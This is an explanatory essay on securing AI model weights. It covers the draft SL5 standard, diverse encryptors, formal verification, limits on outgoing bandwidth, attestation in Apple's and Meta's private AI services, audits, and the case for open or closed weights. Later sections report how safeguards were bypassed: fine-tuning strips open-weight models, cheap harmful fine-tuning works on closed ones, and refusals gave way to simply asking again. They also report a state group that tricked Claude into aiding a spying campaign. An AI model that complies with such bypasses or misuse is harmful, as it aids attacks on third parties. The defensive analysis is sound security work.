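*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft rules for Security Level 5, the highest level that the research organisation RAND has defined for AI systems. This level is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft formally requires diversity through SC-29 (heterogeneity), a control from NIST's catalogue of security measures. Under this control, traffic between two facilities must pass through at least two encryptors in series, made by different suppliers, as in the NSA's Rule of Two.

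Suppose each encryptor has a 1% chance of an exploitable flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. But the suppliers may have made related mistakes. If the second encryptor is flawed in 20% of the cases where the first is, that chance rises to 20% of 1%, or 0.2%.

| Chance that the second is flawed when the first is | Chance that both are flawed | Reduction compared with one encryptor |
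|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 5% | 0.05% | 20 times |
| 20% | 0.2% | 5 times |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2 times |
| 100% (the same device twice) | 1% | None |

In the 20% case, a company that assumed independence would underestimate its risk by a factor of 20. It would still face only a fifth of the risk it would with a single encryptor, and that reduction is probably worth the price of another device for a link that carries valuable secrets.

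As with the NSA's layered products, the benefit depends on how much the two devices differ. Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different manufacturers, but two manufacturers could buy the same chip or build on the same encryption library. A buyer should therefore ask what is inside each device as well as who made it. Both devices may also use the same public cipher. Sharing a cipher as thoroughly tested as AES is reasonable, but having two suppliers then gives no protection if somebody breaks that cipher.

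The benefit of diversity also depends on how the components are arranged. If a company runs two different inference servers side by side, each with access to the model weights, an attacker can steal the weights through a flaw in either one. With the same 1% and 20% figures, the chance that at least one server is flawed is 1% + 1% − 0.2%, or 1.8%, compared with 1% if all the machines run the same server. Using different servers makes it less likely that every machine fails at once, which helps keep a service running, but it makes theft more likely because a thief needs only one copy of the weights.

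NIST's description of the control, which the draft reproduces, also warns that diversity adds complexity and management work, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. In the encryptor example, suppose that running two products creates a 0.5% chance of an error that lets traffic bypass both. The total risk then rises from 0.2% to about 0.7%, which removes most of the benefit over a single encryptor. The link is also less reliable because it needs both devices to work. If each is out of service 1% of the time, at separate times, the link is down about 2% of the time.

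Thiergart and colleagues seem to have taken this burden seriously, since they apply the heterogeneity control only to encryptors between facilities. An encryptor performs a narrow function and several suppliers make suitable products, so adding a second one is fairly easy. Adding a second inference server or GPU driver would be far more work, and putting two of them in series is hard. The draft encourages companies to use a range of hardware suppliers where feasible, but notes that the market may not offer enough of them.

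Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several different approved encryptors in series. Their draft requires staff to carry encrypted storage devices between sites when a transfer is too large for the strict limits on data leaving the machines that hold the weights.

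## Custom-built components for protecting AI models

The best argument for bespoke technology is that an organisation can leave out features it does not need. General-purpose software has many features that any one organisation never uses, and each of them can contain a flaw. A component without them may be small enough for the organisation's staff to check every line, or even to prove that it works. It would then stay secure even if attackers had the source code, so this argument does not depend on secrecy.

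### Why size matters

Size matters most in the trusted computing base, where a flaw in any part can break the security of the whole system. Suppose code has, on average, one exploitable flaw per 50,000 lines, scattered at random.

| Lines of code | Average number of flaws | Chance of having no flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 in 500 million |
| 500,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
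| 10,000 | 0.2 | 82% |

Cutting the largest program in half removes ten flaws but leaves plenty for an attacker who needs only one. The owner gets most of the benefit only when the program becomes very small.

New code probably has more flaws per line, because nobody has spent years finding and fixing them. If it has ten times as many per line, a new 10,000-line program has as many flaws as 100,000 lines of older code. A replacement therefore has to be much smaller than the original to be safer.

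A company that runs one model on one kind of chip may be able to do without most of the code in vLLM, an inference server. Leaving out unneeded code does not always require writing a new program. For example, administrators who had compiled OpenSSL without its heartbeat feature were never exposed to Heartbleed.

### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft

In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, partly to give AI developers and policymakers a shared language for describing threats. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

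| Level | Attackers | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | Several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

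The draft standard for SL5 comes from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies and former government officials. Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures that take years to prepare, so that companies can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their main example is a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself.

They propose a private network with no outside connections that keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that are each at a single site. All work that needs the weights, including training and inference, happens in these enclaves. The machines there run only programs that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code on them interactively. Experiments that AI models write and run take place elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. The strictest rules therefore apply to a small amount of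 software, so researchers can keep working quickly.

The accelerators need special hardware, because Thiergart and colleagues want each one to protect itself from the computer it is plugged into. An accelerator should:

- refuse firmware that the manufacturer has not signed
- block the host computer from reading memory that contains the weights
- encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators
- resist or detect physical tampering
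- provide attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of the firmware it is running.

If an accelerator had these features, the owner would not have to trust the host's operating system or driver to keep the weights secret.

Current chips do not go that far. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected mode of the main processor for some of this isolation, and commercial designs are generally not built to resist physical attacks. Even if every program is signed, an attacker who controls the host might copy the weights out by running several approved operations in an unintended order. The accelerator's firmware could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences. Alternatively, a company could combine many operations into a single program and check that it cannot leak data. This does not require the chip maker's help, but it makes the software more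 complex.

Few AI companies can make their own accelerators, though they can write their own inference servers. Most have to persuade a vendor to add these features before it finishes designing the chip, years before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable chips will arrive in time. If the chips do, many companies may well buy the same ones.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

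One of the draft's defenses relies on the large size of model weights. A hardware device limits how much data can leave an enclave each second, even if intruders control every computer inside. The draft lets each organisation choose the limit.

If the weights fill 2 terabytes (1.6 × 10¹³ bits) and the limit is 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, sending them out takes 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days. The table also includes a 560-gigabyte model, the size of Kimi K2.5.

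| Limit per second | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 560 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 4.4 hours | 75 minutes |
| 10 megabits | 19 days | 5 days |
| 1 megabit | 185 days | 52 days |
| 100 kilobits | 5 years | 17 months |

Attackers who know the device's design and exact limit still cannot send data faster than that limit. To get around it, they would have to break the device or carry a copy of the model out of the building, so the draft also sets strict rules about guards and access. Because the device does one simple job, its owner can check it far more thoroughly than they could check an inference server.

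A link limited to 1 megabit per second can still be useful. A token of English text is about four characters, or 32 bits, so the link can carry around 31,000 tokens a second. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, it can serve about 600 people at once. That could be enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

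An attacker could cut the time from 185 days to 46 by storing each weight with a quarter of the bits, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality. If ten enclaves held the same model, an attacker who controlled all of them could take a tenth of the weights from each in under 19 days. The owner should therefore base the bandwidth limit on the smallest usable copy and apply it to all the exits combined. Legitimate answers also use some of the bandwidth, so an attacker has to go more slowly or risk someone noticing the extra traffic.

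The defense assumes that the model is much larger than anything that has to leave the enclave, so it does little to protect smaller secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can keep its weights in a few central places, but ideas about how to train a model can leak through low-bandwidth channels. A 100-kilobyte description of a training method would pass through the 1-megabit-per-second link in less than a second.

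### NIST's reasons for custom development

The draft also includes NIST's control SA-20, which tells organisations to rewrite or custom-build certain critical components. According to NIST, an organisation may conclude that specific threats and vulnerabilities probably make a component untrustworthy, and that no other measure reduces the risk enough. Building its own version may then give it greater assurance. NIST adds that changing a component makes "standard attacks" less likely to succeed.

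The second argument is weak at SL5, where the attacker is a state that targets one company. Customisation does have one advantage against such an attacker, because it can make substituted parts easier to detect. NIST notes this in its guidance on tampering, which the draft also reproduces. A spy who wants to swap a custom-built device during delivery first has to make a convincing copy of it.

NIST treats custom development as optional. An organisation that decides against it can instead audit the component more closely and restrict access to the component's source code and to powerful system tools. Thiergart and colleagues do not say which components need replacing. The network encryptors they require are commercially available and must meet a published federal standard.

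### What a proof costs and covers

Formal verification can provide the greater assurance NIST has in mind. Engineers write a mathematical specification of what a program must do, then prove that the program meets it for every input the specification allows. A fairly small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues described in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* in 2009. The kernel keeps programs separate, controls what each may do, and leaves nearly everything else to programs outside it. It had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that others could reuse. At the same rate per line of code, a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. Updating the proof for one new feature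 took about another person-year, even though the feature affected less than 5% of the code.

The original seL4 proof covered the C code and assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, several hundred lines of assembly language and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program, but the hardware assumption remained. In 2018 researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. seL4 needed a workaround on those chips, although nothing was wrong with its proof.

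Verified software has also done well against real attackers. An opinion piece in Defense One (2025) describes a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for mathematically verified flight software for a small drone and then had expert teams try to hack it. The teams failed, even though in an early test the attackers had six weeks and the full source code. This is good evidence that software can resist skilled attackers without a secret design, though a test of limited length can't show that the software is "unbreakable", as the article calls it.

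### Proofs written by AI

AI may greatly reduce the work of writing proofs, and nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open source libraries. A Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, including about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into specifications and tried to prove that the programs passed them for all inputs. It found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, and wrote fixes for them.

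These proofs cover less than the seL4 proof. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes. They apply to 239 entry points in the libraries and to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most servers use other processors, so they run different compiled programs.

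A proof of this kind would have ruled out Heartbleed, a memory error, but not ShadowMQ, a flaw that several inference servers shared, because a program can run an attacker's command without crashing. To rule out ShadowMQ, someone would have had to think to specify that the server must never run commands it receives from the network.

Researchers are now trying to prove more ambitious properties of the software that AI runs on. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), an online discussion page, describes a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure AI infrastructure. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a practical test that RAND has paid for. Two teams with different tools will use AI to try to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program in the Linux kernel that encrypts network connections. These lines handle the handshake, in which two computers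 agree on keys. Galois hopes to cut person-years of work to days or weeks, and promises a detailed account of the obstacles if the attempt fails.

WireGuard's handshake relies on elliptic curves, which the weaknesses announced in December 2026 may affect. If someone broke this cryptography, a proof that the code follows the protocol would still be valid, but the connection would no longer be private.

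*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project in which researchers at Imperial College London, EPFL in Switzerland and elsewhere are using AI to build an inference server with machine-checked guarantees. They are particularly concerned about attacks that shut a service down and flaws that leak one customer's data to another when both share a GPU. The British research agency ARIA is funding the work.

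Proofs that took less work to produce would also make verified software easier to change. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a formal-methods specialist's account of working with a group of AI agents, argues that machine checking is what makes code usable when AI writes it so quickly. It also acknowledges that one expert's experience may not generalise. A company whose programmers have never written a specification could find the work much harder.

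None of this requires a custom-built component. seL4 and the libraries in Anthropic's project are open source, so anyone who uses them can benefit from the proofs. Organisations can also share the cost of verifying a component they all use, as they can with AI audits. Writing a new component makes more sense when no shared one is small enough to verify, or when a company needs only a fraction of the shared one's features.

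### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies these ideas to a whole building. Its purpose-built SL5 facilities would run trained models but not train them. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that physically limit data to one direction. A simple data diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a sensor at the other.

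A diode that carries questions into a facility cannot carry weights out, whatever software an attacker controls. But answers have to leave, and weights could leave by the same route, so the exit still needs a limit like the one in the SL5 draft. RAND also wants formally verified protocols for communication between the separate parts. The designers would include only the features the facility needs and apply formal methods to the most critical components, down to their circuits.

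RAND says that organisations can build such a facility today with proven technologies. The SL5 draft is less optimistic and leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available, perhaps partly because it also covers training and research. RAND still recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step, so nobody yet has a finished facility to test.

RAND also accepts that few organisations could use such a facility, because it would have limited connections to the outside, its software would be fixed, and few people could enter. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial projects. A company with millions of customers could keep its most dangerous model there but would have to serve its public models some other way.

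### Maintaining custom code

Most AI software is far too large to replace. IFP, an American think tank, reports that leading AI companies' codebases can run to billions of lines. At seL4's rate, proving a billion lines correct would take more than two million person-years. AI will reduce that figure, perhaps enormously, but someone will still have to decide what each part of the code should do. IFP wants DARPA to develop tools that people without special training can use to replace insecure components with verified ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that proving only the parts that engineers can define precisely would still leave attackers with far fewer openings. Meanwhile, a company can start with the small parts that the others depend on, such as the device that limits outgoing data.

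Patching is slower in a locked-down system because staff have to test and sign each change and, if the component is formally verified, repair its proof. This delay would be dangerous for a server on the public internet, but it matters less in an enclave that outsiders cannot reach. Slow updates also give some protection against malicious releases like LiteLLM's, which the package index blocked long before an enclave's reviewers would have approved them.

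A custom-built component also depends on the few people who understand it. If three engineers know the code, each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, and the company doesn't train anyone else, there is a 12% chance that all three will be gone within three years. Thiergart and colleagues tell organisations to keep the source code, build scripts and tests for custom components so that new staff can maintain them. For a verified component, an organisation would also need the specification and someone who can read it.

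The last difficulty is that fewer people review the code. A proof partly makes up for this, since a proof checker is more thorough than any number of readers, but only for the properties in the specification. Reviewers can still notice what the specification leaves out, and outsiders may be more likely to do so than the people who wrote it.

RAND and the SL5 task force have published their plans, so outsiders can at least look for mistakes in the designs. Thiergart and colleagues invite AI companies, government agencies and security researchers to comment on theirs. But they don't expect companies to publish everything. They list a company's research software among the assets to protect, because a rival could use it to build a similar model. They also repeat NIST's advice to supplement hardware's other protections by making it harder to reverse-engineer. According to MATS, a research training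 programme, the SL5 team is now building mock data centres with AI companies, which should reveal some practical problems before anyone pays for a real one.

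## Closed systems that outsiders can check

Outsiders can't tell from a published design whether a company built the system as planned, and the company may not want to publish all the code. Outsiders can still check parts of a closed system in several ways.

| Method | Who examines the system | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published binaries | Anyone willing to reverse-engineer them | Whether the company runs the same software |
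| Source code shown to selected reviewers | People the company picks | Whether the running program came from that source |
| Paid audit | A firm the company hires | Anything outside the contract, and later changes |
| Bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) | Anyone who wants the reward | Whether enough skilled people looked |
| Attestation with a public log | Users' devices, automatically | Whether the logged software is secure |

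The methods offset some of each other's weaknesses, so they work better together. Apple has used all five for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac.

### How Private Cloud Compute works

A large model has to read a request in unencrypted form. Users of most AI services therefore have to trust the company not to store what they send, and they cannot tell if it changes its software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company tried to make its promises checkable when it introduced the service in 2024:

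1. **Custom hardware.** Apple builds the servers around its own chips. It takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, and checks the server again when it reaches the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process. Each server that passes receives a certificate.
2. **A reduced operating system.** The servers run a cut-down version of the software in Apple's phones and computers. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, because administrators could use either to see users' requests. A server runs only code that Apple has signed.
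3. **A public log.** Apple records a digital fingerprint of every release, called a measurement, in a log that anyone can read. It can add entries but cannot remove one without detection. It promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the entry, or sooner if an update is available.
4. **A check by the user's device.** Each server sends an attestation of the software it is running. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers with a valid certificate and logged software can read it. If no server qualifies, the phone doesn't send the request.

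PCC also makes it hard to spy on a particular person. Another company relays each request, which hides the user's IP address, and the phone encrypts the request for only a few servers. An attacker who controls one server would see a small share of the traffic and could not choose whose requests those were.

Software can be logged without anyone outside Apple having read it. Under the 90-day rule, a phone may trust a release for up to three months before researchers can inspect it. If Apple logged a version that secretly copied requests, phones would accept it. But Apple would then have to publish the evidence or visibly break its promise, which gives it a strong reason not to try.

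Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is custom-built and mostly closed source, yet Apple deliberately makes the binaries available to everyone, including attackers. Apple gets the benefits of a small, purpose-built system without depending on secrecy for its main protection.

### What researchers can see and what they found

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual version of a PCC server that runs on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can send requests to demonstration models, change the software and watch what happens. Under a limited licence, they can also read the source code of a few components, including those that check attestations and filter the server's logs. Most of the source code remains private. The virtual server has an adapted kernel and a simulated security chip, so some flaws in a real server may not appear in it.

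Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs any code with any privileges, and up to $50,000 for a leak caused by a configuration error. In Park and Park's game, the research tools lower everyone's examination cost, while the bounty raises the reward only for honest searchers. With an examination cost of 3, raising an honest searcher's reward from 2 to 10 cuts the advantage they need from 150 percentage points to 30, the same advantage a criminal needs. A state might still value a flaw at far more than $1 million.

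The programme has led to at least one important discovery. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that Drinor, a researcher at Sentry Security, found a flaw in the first program that starts on a PCC server. The program unpacked archives without properly checking the file names inside, so a malicious archive could write files outside its own folder. Drinor used this to add a settings file that sent the server's logs to another machine. The logs revealed which app had sent a request and how long the prompt was, but the article mentions no leak of the prompt itself.

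The attestation covered the approved programs but not the settings files on the server's writable disk, so an altered server looked the same as a clean one. Drinor tested the attack only on the virtual server. Apple fixed the flaw and paid $150,000.

According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an attacker would have needed a privileged network position to exploit the flaw, which was in every earlier release. If so, the auditors and selected researchers who saw PCC before the public did not get the flaw fixed. Opening the system to everyone helped, but it was not until May 2026 that the flaw was publicly documented.

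### Meta's service and its audits

Meta has built a similar service, Private Processing, so that WhatsApp users can have AI summarise their messages without Meta reading them. It uses AMD and NVIDIA chips that provide a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory is unreadable to the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the user's phone compares the server's measurements with a record held by a third party.

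Meta hired two security companies, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, to examine WhatsApp's Private Processing system. NCC Group (2025) mainly reviewed source code and spent 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks, and its *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues: 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. NCC Group reported another 21, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

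One of the high-severity issues was that the attestations lacked a guarantee of freshness. Without one, an attacker may be able to present old evidence as current. A common remedy is for the phone to send a new random number each time and require the server to include it in the signed reply. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the eight high-severity issues could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy protections. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports that Meta addressed all 28 issues before releasing the feature.

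The audits show that a system can have attestation, protected hardware and a public record and still have serious flaws in how these parts fit together. The audit numbers don't show that Meta's design was worse than Apple's, because the auditors were examining unreleased software, had its source code and counted minor issues. Apple's early reviewers may also have reported similar problems privately.

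An audit also covers only the system the auditors saw. Meta revised its security guide, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in March and October 2026. A log can record each new version automatically, but somebody has to examine the changes.

flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, objects that neither company has a reproducible build. This is a way of compiling a program so that the same source always gives exactly the same binary. Anyone with the source could then compile it and compare the result with the measurement in the log. Without this, a company could show reviewers harmless source code and run something else.

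The gap is less serious for PCC than the post suggests, because Apple publishes the binaries that its servers attest to. Researchers can examine these binaries directly, and AI models have made this much easier. The gap would be more serious for a company that let reviewers see only its source code.

### What attestation depends on

Attestation can protect a model's weights as well as users' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted until a TEE needs them:

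1. The inference program starts inside the TEE and copies in the encrypted weights.
2. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the program's measurement and a temporary public key.
3. A separate key service checks that the model's owner has approved this program.
4. The service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key, so only the program in the TEE can read it.

The inference program contains no secrets, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that someone could reverse-engineer it. This is close to what Kerckhoffs wanted. The owner can publish the program for inspection and still keep the weights secret, as long as the keys are safe.

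The key service can be a weak point if it runs in the owner's cloud account, because an attacker who takes over an administrator's login could change the rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. For models that need Security Level 4 or 5, RAND therefore wants the TEE to generate and keep the key itself.

All of this depends on the hardware's root of trust, which includes the secret key that signs attestations. Anyone checking an attestation must assume that this key has not leaked and that the chip measures software correctly. Outsiders can rarely verify either, because the circuits and much of the firmware are closed. A customer who uses a TEE in someone else's data centre therefore relies less on the operator and more on the chip maker. In the original version of PCC, Apple is both the operator and the chip maker. It also signs the server software and writes the phone software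 that checks the servers' chips and software.

In 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks on TEEs in Intel and AMD processors. They inserted an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory, where it could observe or interfere with the encrypted data. In some attacks they recovered keys used for attestation, which let them forge evidence that a machine was running approved software. Such forgeries could also undermine a protected GPU that relied on the processor's attestation.

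These attacks require physical access to the machine, and chip makers did not design their protections to stop them. Trusted execution environments are still useful against a remote intruder, but much weaker against a dishonest technician or a government that controls the building. A public log of software does not help if the attacker can forge an attestation that the machine is running software listed in the log.

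Apple faced this problem in 2026 when it extended PCC to Intel and NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that, as well as using TEEs, the company keeps a permanent record of the hardware and requires attestation for the most sensitive components from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. Google Cloud says that Google and Apple also developed open source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

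Using two different roots of trust is sensible, but they are in the same building, so someone who can tamper with one may be able to reach the other. Apple was still phasing in some of the protections during the summer of 2026.

### Who chooses the reviewers

A company that hires reviewers normally chooses them, pays them and decides what they examine. It may also decide what they can publish. Reviewers who want more work from the company have a reason to soften their criticism, although a reputation for missing flaws would also lose them business.

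An audit's scope can matter more than its verdict. The accounting firm EY (2026) examined how Apple checks and certifies new PCC servers, and judged the controls on that process effective for the year to April 2026. It did not assess Apple's wider cybersecurity or the physical security provided by three companies that host some of the servers. Apple reviews other auditors' reports on those companies. EY wrote its report for Apple and certain customers and researchers, with a notice that other readers should not rely on it. Someone told only that PCC had "passed an audit" would probably assume that the audit covered much more.

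Meta's audits are more informative to outsiders because the public can read the individual findings. A company could go further by agreeing in advance to let reviewers publish any finding after a fixed period for repairs, so that it could not suppress a bad result.

A few paid experts have some advantages over a large number of volunteers. They can see the source code and question the programmers, and they have to examine dull parts that volunteers might skip. Trail of Bits found 28 issues in 12 weeks, which is a good result. But the five experts who approved the Skipjack cipher did not report how thin its safety margin was. Outsiders discovered this within months of the cipher's publication.

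A company that hires two teams can estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 30, including 15 of the first team's 20. The second team therefore found 75% of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all the flaws, there are 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 in total. The teams have found 35, so about 5 remain. If they had only 5 flaws in common, the same calculation would give a total of 120, with 75 not yet found.

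The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. But both teams are likely to notice the obvious ones, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes, and the estimate is then too low. If the teams examined different parts of the system, the company can learn little from a small overlap. If the audits were similar, it can still treat a small overlap as a reason to pay for another audit or open the system to more people.

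### The six companies' promise to hire auditors

Outside review of American AI companies is about to become more common. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor and a board committee that receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

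The companies set dates in December, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. They agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They must have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

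The accord covers only part of what an outsider would want to know about security. The controls that Mascellino lists mostly concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems, rather than whether someone could steal the weights. The companies choose their own auditors, who report to a committee of the company's board. Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the findings. A company could keep the promise with a narrow, confidential audit, or it could hire a team, give it access to the company's code and machines, and publish the results.

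Better technology could make auditors less dependent on what a company chooses to show them. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes extending attestation from single chips to whole data centres, and adding tamper-evident cameras and records of who enters. An auditor could then check continuously that a company was following its security rules, without seeing the weights or all of the code. Many of the components exist, but Aarne describes them as a patchwork that still needs research and common standards. The auditors hired by the end of December will probably have to rely mainly on documents, interviews and whatever access they can negotiate.

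## Open and closed model weights

Auditors can check how a company protects its model weights, but some developers publish theirs. Z.ai, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its GLM models, and OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their strongest models. The arguments for and against publishing weights resemble those about source code, but weights differ from code in ways that change some of the conclusions.

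### A design or a key?

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public, as long as the key is secret. Weights resemble a design because they determine how the model behaves. If a company treated them as a design, it would need safeguards that still work after an attacker gets the weights, and nobody knows how to build these reliably. Anyone with a copy of the weights can alter the safeguards built into them, and can run the model without the filters on the owner's servers.

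Model weights are like a key in that anyone who has them can use the model without permission. An owner can replace a stolen key so that the old one no longer works, but if a company trains a new model after a theft, the thief still has a working copy of the old model.

Model weights are the valuable thing itself, whereas a design or a key protects something else, so both comparisons fail. A company that keeps its weights secret can still follow Kerckhoffs's principle by assuming that attackers know how it guards the weights and relying on encryption keys and physical limits to stop them. The principle doesn't cover whether the weights should be secret, which depends on who would use a published copy and for what.

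### Know-how as a secret

A company must also decide how closely to guard what it knows about training models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "algorithmic insights" for the most useful parts of this knowledge, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include new model architectures, ways of cleaning training data and methods for running finished models faster. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who obtained two years' worth of them could match a model's performance using an eighth of the computing power.

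Many employees need this know-how to do their jobs, and some of the best ideas are short enough to explain in casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an insight can leak, and the experts they consulted thought that human sources and careless staff were serious risks whatever the attacker's resources. Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. To defend against the most capable states, a company might also have to restrict its researchers' travel and conversations and get the government's help. Researchers who can't talk freely will probably make fewer discoveries.

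A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a stolen training method helps only someone with chips, data and engineers. That person can then use the method to improve every later model. The method loses its value when other researchers discover it independently, which can take weeks or years.

Publishing weights reveals some of the know-how behind them, but developers can still keep most of the training recipe secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. In this respect, an open-weight model resembles a free program distributed only as a binary.

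### The case for closed weights

People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have made thousands of versions of open text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. Most users don't need to learn how, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). They acknowledge this even though some of them work for Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in open weights.

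Open-weight models often have few safeguards to remove. In a test by the non-profit SaferAI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but testers got past this by asking again.

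*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness if their owners sell fine-tuning as a service. It cites research in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, compromised a model's safeguards. That is a good reason for companies to supervise fine-tuning. But OpenAI can inspect the examples, close the account or withdraw the service, none of which is possible once people have downloaded a model.

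A developer cannot recall model weights once it has released them. If it is unsure how dangerous a model is, it can keep the weights closed for a few months and release them later. It would lose some users and goodwill by waiting, but a mistaken release would be permanent.

Controlled access also lets the owner see misuse. Resilient Cyber (2026), a security newsletter that mostly argues for openness, describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state group. The attackers tricked Claude into working against about 30 targets and let it do 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic noticed, banned the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no AI company would have been able to notice. However, monitoring did not stop the attackers from getting started, and a more careful group might have spread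 its work over many accounts to avoid detection.

### The case for open weights

The power to withdraw a model can also hurt honest users. In June 2026, about three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign access to both. The government lifted the restrictions about 18 days later, but customers abroad had learned that they could suddenly lose a model. Nobody can switch off a model that runs on a customer's own computers. The customer can also keep confidential data on site and work without an internet connection. Mozilla mentions farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves in places with no signal.

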